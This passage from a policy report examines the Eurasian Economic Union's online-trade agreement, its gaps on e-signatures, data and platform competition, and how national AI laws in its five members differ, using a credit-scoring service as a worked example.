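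The protocol also lets members charge VAT on these foreign purchases, which could partly offset the effect of the lower duty on sellers inside the Union. Russia's finance ministry proposed in April 2026 to introduce the tax at 7 per cent in 2027, raise it to 14 per cent in 2028 and apply the standard 22 per cent from 2029, according to ConsultantPlus's *Предложены новые правила регулирования трансграничной электронной торговли* (2026). The platforms would collect it. If Russia adopts this plan, a cheap parcel from abroad will still be exempt from customs duty but will lose much of its tax advantage over goods from ordinary shops.

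### An order from Belarus to Kazakhstan

Suppose a woman in Almaty orders an electric kettle from a small shop in Minsk through a marketplace based in Moscow. The agreement would affect some steps of this sale much more than others.

1. *The shop lists the kettle.* The marketplace may not charge the shop a higher commission because it is Belarusian. Once the Commission adopts the detailed rules, the shop will also fill in a product card that follows a common format. One further check comes from Russia's platform law and has nothing to do with the agreement. Where Union technical regulations apply to a product, Russian marketplaces look for its certificate or declaration of conformity in the Union's register, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin said, according to Mislivskaya's *Мишустин: Маркетплейсы в ЕАЭС будут работать по единым правилам* (2026). He asked the other members to keep their entries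 up to date. If Belarus is slow to do so, the marketplace could turn away a perfectly legal kettle.

2. *The buyer places her order.* She will see information about it in a common form, again only after the Commission has adopted the rules. The marketplace must protect her personal data and observe limits on advertising messages. Kazakhstan's own data law continues to apply to her information.

3. *The shop and the marketplace exchange documents.* The agreement gives them a basis for doing this electronically. Whether they can give up paper altogether depends on whether each side's signature is valid in the other's country.

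4. *The kettle travels through Russia to Kazakhstan.* Nothing changes here. The buyer pays no customs duty now and will pay none under the agreement, and existing tax rules continue to apply.

5. *The buyer changes her mind.* She has 14 days to return the kettle, wherever the shop is located. At present she may first have to work out which country's return period applies.

6. *The shop refuses a refund.* She can try to settle the dispute out of court, and if that fails she can pursue it in Kazakhstan without suing in Minsk or Moscow.

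Even if the buyer wins a ruling in Kazakhstan, she may be unable to enforce it against a shop in Belarus, because the published terms do not cover enforcement. For a cheap kettle, complaining to the marketplace would probably work better, especially if it has not yet paid the shop. The Commission's later rules on refunds may therefore matter more to ordinary buyers than the rule on jurisdiction.

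### Ratification and the starting date

None of the five states appears to have announced ratification by early December 2026, and the agreement has no published starting date. BelTA's report on the signing and Interfax's, *EAEU countries' heads of govt approve agreement regulating online trade within union* (2026), give neither a date nor a timetable. The prime ministers signed the agreement after the planned launch date of early 2026.

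Agreements within the Union usually take effect only after the last member confirms that it has finished its domestic procedures. If that rule applies here, one slow parliament could delay the agreement for everyone. Armenia is the obvious risk, given the dispute over its membership, and it is unclear whether the other four members could start without it.

Reshetnikov said signing the agreement does not in itself require changes to national law. Russia may still amend its platform law later, once the members settle common rules on returns, product cards and order information. While drafting the Union rules, officials will compare them with the Russian law, Prime reported. The Russian law could easily become the template, since Russia is the largest market and its marketplaces already have to comply with it. Harmonization may then mean that the other four members move closer to Russian practice.

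### Electronic signatures

An electronic signature shows who signed a document and whether anyone has altered it since. The recipient checks the signature using a certificate from an organization that the signer's country trusts. A company in Kazakhstan may have no simple way to check a certificate from Belarus, and Kazakhstan's courts may not treat the signature as equal to one on paper.

Annex 3 of the Treaty already offers part of a solution. It provides for "trusted third parties", organizations that verify the signatures on electronic documents, and for shared legal and technical conditions under which members can rely on their verification. This arrangement is for exchanges between public authorities and does not give private companies a general right to have their signatures recognized across the Union.

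The Strategic Directions promised a wider act on signatures, limited to fields the members would choose. A government could therefore accept foreign signatures on invoices, for example, but refuse them on property deeds. The members still disagreed about electronic documents in July 2025, and no general act on signatures appears to have followed.

The e-trade agreement may provide a narrower version. Slepnev said that it would let businesses use electronic documents, which should reduce paperwork and costs. However, the published summaries do not mention recognition of signatures. The members could agree in principle to accept electronic invoices and still disagree about which signatures make them valid. This would have little effect on consumers, who do not normally need a certified signature to buy something online, but much more on sellers and marketplaces, which exchange contracts and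 accounting documents all the time.

### Data circulation and personal data

The largest gap in the Union's digital rules is the lack of a long-planned treaty on data circulation and personal data. The Commission does not appear to have published an agreed draft, and member governments have not made their positions public.

National data storage laws illustrate the difficulty of setting common rules. Since 2015, Russia has required companies to keep Russian citizens' personal data in databases inside the country, and Kazakhstan introduced a similar requirement in 2016. A marketplace that serves both countries may therefore have to maintain storage in each. A treaty could let it use one database for the whole Union, but each government would have to trust the others' security services, regulators and courts with its citizens' information. A treaty could instead leave the storage rules alone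 and set common standards for consent, security and transfers. That would be easier to agree on but would save companies less money.

The e-trade agreement takes a step in this second direction by making personal data protection part of online trade. It covers only that trade, so it could not serve as the legal basis for other data exchanges, such as sharing medical records or Belarus's proposed common data space for training AI.

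### Competition rules for digital platforms

The Union's general competition rules already apply to large platforms. Article 76 of the Treaty forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, for example by creating discriminatory conditions. The Commission can investigate and fine companies when a breach affects competition on a cross-border market, meaning one that covers at least two member states.

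These rules fit some platform problems badly because the Commission must first define the market and show that the company dominates it. This is difficult for a marketplace that serves both buyers and sellers and competes with ordinary shops. The equal treatment duty in the e-trade agreement seems to avoid this difficulty because, as described, it applies to every marketplace. A Belarusian seller who pays an unfair commission would not have to prove that the marketplace is dominant. However, the published accounts do not specify which body would enforce the duty or the penalty for breaking it.

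The duty also covers only discrimination between sellers from different member states. It would not help a seller whose products a marketplace ranks below its own brand in search results, if the marketplace does the same to sellers from all five countries. Some jurisdictions have special rules for this kind of conduct by large platforms, but the Commission does not appear to have proposed any for the Union.

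The Union's general competition law may still change. According to the Eurasian Economic Commission's *General Statement* (2026), delivered in Geneva in July, the UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, assessed the Union's competition rules, and the Commission is using its recommendations to improve them. The statement does not mention digital platforms. Russia has the clearest known position among the members, since it has passed its own platform law and is willing to adjust parts of it to common rules on online trade. Its government has said little in public about whether it would also accept the Commission as a regulator of Russia's largest marketplaces.

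### Status in early December 2026

| Measure | Status | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| E-trade agreement | Signed on 7 August 2026 | Domestic procedures in the member states; no starting date announced |
| Detailed rules on product cards, order information and returns | Only proposed | Decisions by the Commission |
| Customs rules for online purchases from outside the Union | Approved, not yet in force | Due to start on 1 January 2027 |
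| Verification of signatures between public authorities | Treaty provisions in force | Does not extend to private trade in general |
| General recognition of electronic signatures | Only proposed | An act, and a choice of the fields it would cover |
| Treaty on data circulation and personal data | Only proposed | A published draft, then signature and ratification |
| General competition rules | In force | Already apply to dominant platforms on cross-border markets |
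| Special competition rules for platforms | No known proposal | A proposal from the Commission or a member |

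## National AI laws and the limits on common rules

The Union has no general law on AI, so a company that sells an AI service across it has to follow each member's rules. By early December 2026, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Russia had AI legislation in force. Belarus was drafting a law, and Armenia relied mostly on its general laws.

The Eurasian Development Bank compared these rules in June in *Искусственный интеллект в повестках стран — участниц ЕАБР* (2026). The report's chapter on Russia is out of date because it describes a broader bill than the law Russia adopted in July.

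### The rules in each state

| State | Legal status | Definition of AI | Risk classes | Labelling | Liability | Lead body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | AI law in force since 18 January 2026 | A tool that people use for specific objectives | Yes | Compulsory for synthetic content | Owners, holders and users, according to their role | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
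| Kyrgyzstan | Digital Code of 31 July 2025, in force | A digital system that makes forecasts, recommendations or decisions with some autonomy | One special class, "increased danger" | Compulsory for deepfakes | Owners have safety duties; no known special rule on compensation | The president's administrative directorate |
| Russia | AI law in force since 1 September 2026, with some parts due on 1 March 2027 | Main rules cover only large models with at least 1 billion parameters | None | Voluntary | No special rules | Ministry of Digital Development |
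| Belarus | Law in preparation | None in a dedicated law | None | No known general rule | General law | Ministry of Communications and Informatization |
| Armenia | No general AI law | None in a dedicated law | None | Compulsory for broadcasters and audiovisual services | General law | Ministry of High-Tech Industry |

Kazakhstan's law applies to AI systems in general. President Tokayev signed it on 17 November 2025, and EY (2025) gives the starting date as 18 January 2026. The law classifies systems by their autonomy and their risk to safety and rights. It bans systems that manipulate people's behaviour, exploit their vulnerabilities, give them a "social rating" or detect their emotions without consent. Owners and holders of AI systems must manage risks, keep the systems safe and support users, according to Tengrinews' *Tokayev signs law on artificial intelligence*. Tokayev also signed a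 Digital Code on 9 January 2026, which sets the wider framework for digital systems and citizens' rights.

Kyrgyzstan regulates AI through its Digital Code, which also covers data centres and telecommunications networks, and has no separate AI law. Owners of AI systems assess how dangerous their own systems are, using a method they choose within limits the government sets, and publish both the method and the result in plain language. This lets outsiders check the assessment, but owners have an interest in finding their systems harmless.

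The owner of a system of increased danger must also manage risks throughout the system's life, prepare technical documents, keep logs and declare before launch that the system meets the Code's requirements. If the owner breaks the rules, the authorities can order it to suspend development, but only a court can end the project. In April 2026 the president's administrative directorate took over digital policy from the former digital ministry.

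Russia's law is much narrower. President Putin signed it in late July, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026). It covers "large foundation models", general-purpose systems, such as YandexGPT and ChatGPT, on which developers can build other software. Computer vision, recommendation systems and other specialized models fall outside it, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

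Legislators dropped the earlier bill's rules on liability and its ban on cross-border AI. They also made labelling voluntary, whereas the bill described in the bank's review made it compulsory. Large social media platforms will only have to give users the option of labelling AI content. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) points out that the law endorses risk-based regulation but sets no levels of risk and does not assign responsibility for damage.

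Most of the law concerns support for Russian developers. It creates two categories of model, "sovereign" and "national", which qualify for state aid. The developer must be under Russian control, and the data must stay in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. A sovereign model must be entirely Russian, but a national model may include foreign open-source components. From 1 March 2027 the government will be able to specify cases in which only these models are allowed. Systems already in use by then have until 1 September 2032 to comply if they process and store their data in Russia (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*).

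The detailed rules on these two categories are still drafts. The digital ministry published them for public consultation in late November, and most should take effect on 1 March 2027, according to Life.ru's *Минцифры определило требования к ИИ-моделям* (2026).

A separate draft government decree would make the digital ministry Russia's central authority on AI safety. It could reach further than the law, because it also covers companies that merely use AI, including online marketplaces. The ministry estimated the cost to business at almost 3 billion roubles and refused a request to exempt marketplaces, according to CNews' *Россиян спасут от опасного ИИ Ozon и Wildberries* (2026). The decree could have taken effect on 1 October. But on 3 November CNews reported that the government had yet to consider a draft giving the ministry powers to coordinate the introduction of AI, apparently the same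 decree. It is unclear whether the government has approved it since.

Belarus has set up a working group of 42 officials to prepare its AI law and plans ten national standards. In October it was still working on the law and a broader policy concept, according to RAPSI's *МПА СНГ: необходимо выработать общие подходы к регулированию ИИ в науке* (2026).

Armenia applies its laws on personal data and cybersecurity to AI. In April 2026 its parliament required broadcasters and audiovisual services to label content that AI has created or substantially changed. The development bank notes that Armenia has no body to coordinate AI policy across ministries.

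### One credit-scoring service in five states

Suppose a company in Astana sells banks a service that estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The service uses a small machine-learning model trained on incomes, debts and payment records. About 75 per cent of Kazakhstan's banks already use AI for tasks such as credit scoring and fraud detection, according to the development bank.

In Kazakhstan, the company has to classify the system, manage its risks and support the banks that use it. It must also meet data protection and confidentiality requirements, which PwC's *The President signed the Law “On Artificial Intelligence”* lists as conditions for using AI. The ban on social rating probably does not affect a score that uses only payment records. This would be less certain if the company added applicants' friendships or political posts.

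Kyrgyzstan's Code requires the company to assess its system's danger and publish the result. People must also be able to understand and recheck the grounds for an AI system's decision, and users must know when they are dealing with AI. A bank could not simply tell an applicant that an AI system had rejected the application. The extra duties apply only to systems in the class of increased danger. The Code automatically puts AI used for "digital well-being" services in this class, but credit scoring is not clearly such a service.

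Russia's AI law would not apply to the service because the model is too small and specialized. The company's main duties come from the personal data law, which restricts automated processing that could affect a person's rights. The company must first collect Russian applicants' data in a database inside Russia. If it then sends the data to Astana for scoring, it must notify the communications regulator, Roskomnadzor. The AI law could become relevant if the company added a large language model to explain decisions to applicants.

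Belarus and Armenia have no AI law that the company would need to follow, so it would follow their general rules on personal data, banking and consumer protection. Armenia's labelling rule does not apply because a credit score is not audiovisual content.

A common rule would have to settle several differences before the company could offer one service everywhere:

- *Scope.* Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan regulate small scoring models as AI, while Russia does not.
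- *Risk assessment.* The company needs a single assessment that all five regulators accept.
- *Applicants' rights.* An applicant in Minsk should get the same notice, explanation and chance of review as one in Bishkek.
- *Data storage.* Under the Russian and Kazakh storage laws, one shared database would not be enough.
- *Liability.* If the model wrongly rejects a good borrower, the members need a common way to divide responsibility between the bank and the developer.

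The members would not have to agree on everything. Labelling is irrelevant to credit scoring, and Russia could keep its support for large models. Each state could also keep its own regulator if the regulators accepted each other's checks.

Differences in data storage rules would be the hardest to remove, since they involve security as well as consumer protection. The company could avoid part of the problem by running a copy of the model in each country, but it would lose much of the saving from a common market. Even a perfect common rule on AI would leave separate banking rules in place, and these may be a bigger obstacle for a foreign credit-scoring company.

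### The model law of the Commonwealth of Independent States

The five governments could copy an existing model law on AI from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a wider group of post-Soviet countries. Belarus proposed the law in 2023, and an institute of its National Academy of Sciences drafted it. The CIS Interparliamentary Assembly, which writes model laws for national parliaments, adopted it in April 2025. It covers AI from research and design through to operation and disposal.

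A model law is easier to adopt than a Union act because no government has to give anything up. *Model Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and other Advanced Technologies* (Tereschenko and Tokolov, 2025) explains that the Assembly's texts are non-binding and aim to make national laws "similar (comparable)". A parliament can adopt the definitions, change the liability rules and leave out the rest. A Union act on AI would need all five governments to agree on the same text.

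So far, the model law does not seem to have brought national laws much closer together. Kyrgyzstan adopted its Code three months after the model law, Kazakhstan adopted its AI law seven months after, and Russia followed in July 2026. The first two laws were probably too far advanced to change much. Russia had more time but chose a law limited to large models.

Before the Assembly adopted the model law, Tereschenko and Tokolov identified scope and liability as problems common to the CIS countries. These are still two of the main differences in the credit-scoring example.

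Similar laws would also solve only part of the company's problem. Even if all five parliaments copied the model law word for word, the company could still face five regulators and five sets of paperwork. A single approval would count everywhere only if the governments agreed to recognize each other's decisions, and a non-binding model law cannot make them do that. It could still make a Union agreement easier to reach by giving the members the same definitions. Belarus is the most likely to use the model law because Belarusian experts wrote it and the country has not yet passed its own AI law.

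### Armenia and the European Union

Armenia's plans to join the European Union (EU) make any long-term commitment to common rules uncertain. Armenia's parliament passed a law in 2025 to start the process of joining. The country cannot belong to both unions, because each applies its own external customs tariff.

The other four states do not appear to have suspended the Treaty for Armenia by early December. Their presidents could consider the October report on suspension at their usual year-end summit.

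The immediate problem for AI rules is timing. An agreement that takes years to ratify might reach Armenia's parliament just as the country is adopting EU law instead. If the other four members suspended Armenia, they could agree on rules without it, but the credit-scoring company would then need separate arrangements for the Armenian market.

The EU's AI Act treats assessing a person's creditworthiness as a high-risk use and imposes duties on risk management, documentation and record-keeping. Kyrgyzstan imposes similar duties for systems of increased danger. If the Eurasian Economic Union wrote its rules along these lines, their content would not require Armenia to move away from EU law.

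On 27 January 2026, Armenia also signed the Framework Convention on AI of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU. The development bank describes the convention as the first legally binding international treaty on AI. It will bind Armenia only after ratification. The convention requires states to manage AI's risks to human rights, so a Union agreement with weaker protections could create a conflict.

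### Kazakhstan's and Armenia's ties with the United States

Kazakhstan's membership of the US-led AI Opportunity Partnership concerns computing more than law. According to the Government of Kazakhstan, the joint statement that Deputy Prime Minister Zhaslan Madiyev signed focuses on critical minerals, energy, data centres and semiconductors. Its call for "pro-innovation regulation" is too vague to rule out common safety requirements, and Kazakhstan's own law already has bans and risk classes.

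Chips are a more serious constraint. Kazakhstan's national supercomputer uses processors from the American company Nvidia, and the country plans a data centre zone with a projected investment of about $30 billion. In Armenia, the American company Firebird AI plans to install 41,000 Nvidia processors under a US export licence.

Russia, by contrast, has lost its main supplier of AI processors. About 90 per cent of its AI hardware used Nvidia processors before the company left the Russian market, the development bank reports. If Kazakhstan or Armenia let Russian developers use their new computing centres, they could lose their own supply of American chips. That risk would make it hard to create the common computing capacity that Kyrgyzstan's president has proposed, even if all five members agreed on every legal question.

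### Russia's call for common rules

At a Moscow forum in October, Russian Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko called for common world rules on AI that do not hold back development, CNews reported. He said national AI laws may contradict each other while the technology crosses borders. Russia is one of the 38 founding members of a world AI organization set up in Shanghai in July 2026, according to RAPSI's *Путин: в развитии ИИ важно сочетать суверенитет и международное сотрудничество* (2026).

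Russia is creating rules that could keep out AI developers from its partner states. A model developed and controlled in Kazakhstan cannot qualify as sovereign or national, however safe it is, because its developer is not under Russian control. If the Russian government required sovereign or national models in hospitals or banks, it would exclude developers from the other four member states along with those from the United States and China. Kazakh investors could take a minority stake in a Russian developer, but the Russian side would keep control.

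Governments understandably want control over the systems that run their public services. Putin argues that technological sovereignty and international cooperation should go together. However, almost all of Russia's major AI systems already rely on foreign models, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), and Russian start-ups use open Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The rules on national models allow this as long as the foreign components are open-source.

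Russia could therefore accommodate its Union partners without giving up much independence, for example by letting developers from any member state qualify if they process Russian data in Russia. None of the published drafts appears to offer this. The Joint Statement's clause on digital sovereignty also gives Russia a political justification for keeping the restriction.

### Whether to align the laws now

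The case against early harmonization is partly political. Armenia may leave, Russia wants to favour its own developers, and any one government can block a binding act. The members have also just started to apply their laws, so they know little about which duties prevent harm and which only produce paperwork. If they put a poor rule into a treaty, all five governments would have to agree to correct it.

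The members have reason to act now because their AI laws still have more gaps than conflicts. Russia does not grade AI systems by risk, Belarus has no AI law and Armenia has no general AI rules, so in many areas the members would be adding rules rather than replacing them. Agreeing on common rules will become harder once companies have paid to comply with national systems and regulators are used to their powers. Russia's long transition period gives it some time to adjust its rules on sovereign models, but once public bodies have bought those models, they will have little reason to open the market.

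Early action is easier to justify for ordinary safety rules than for rules on sovereign models or data storage. The members could start with a common risk assessment form, which each regulator would accept from companies in the other four states. Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan already require much of the work needed to complete such a form. Russia would have to decide whether to apply it to specialized systems, which its AI law excludes.

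Belarus could take part most easily, because it can still write the common form into its bill. If it follows Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, three of the five members will regulate AI by risk. If it follows Russia and covers only large models, the credit-scoring company will still have no AI-specific rules to follow in Belarus, and the members will be further from agreeing on what a common law should cover.
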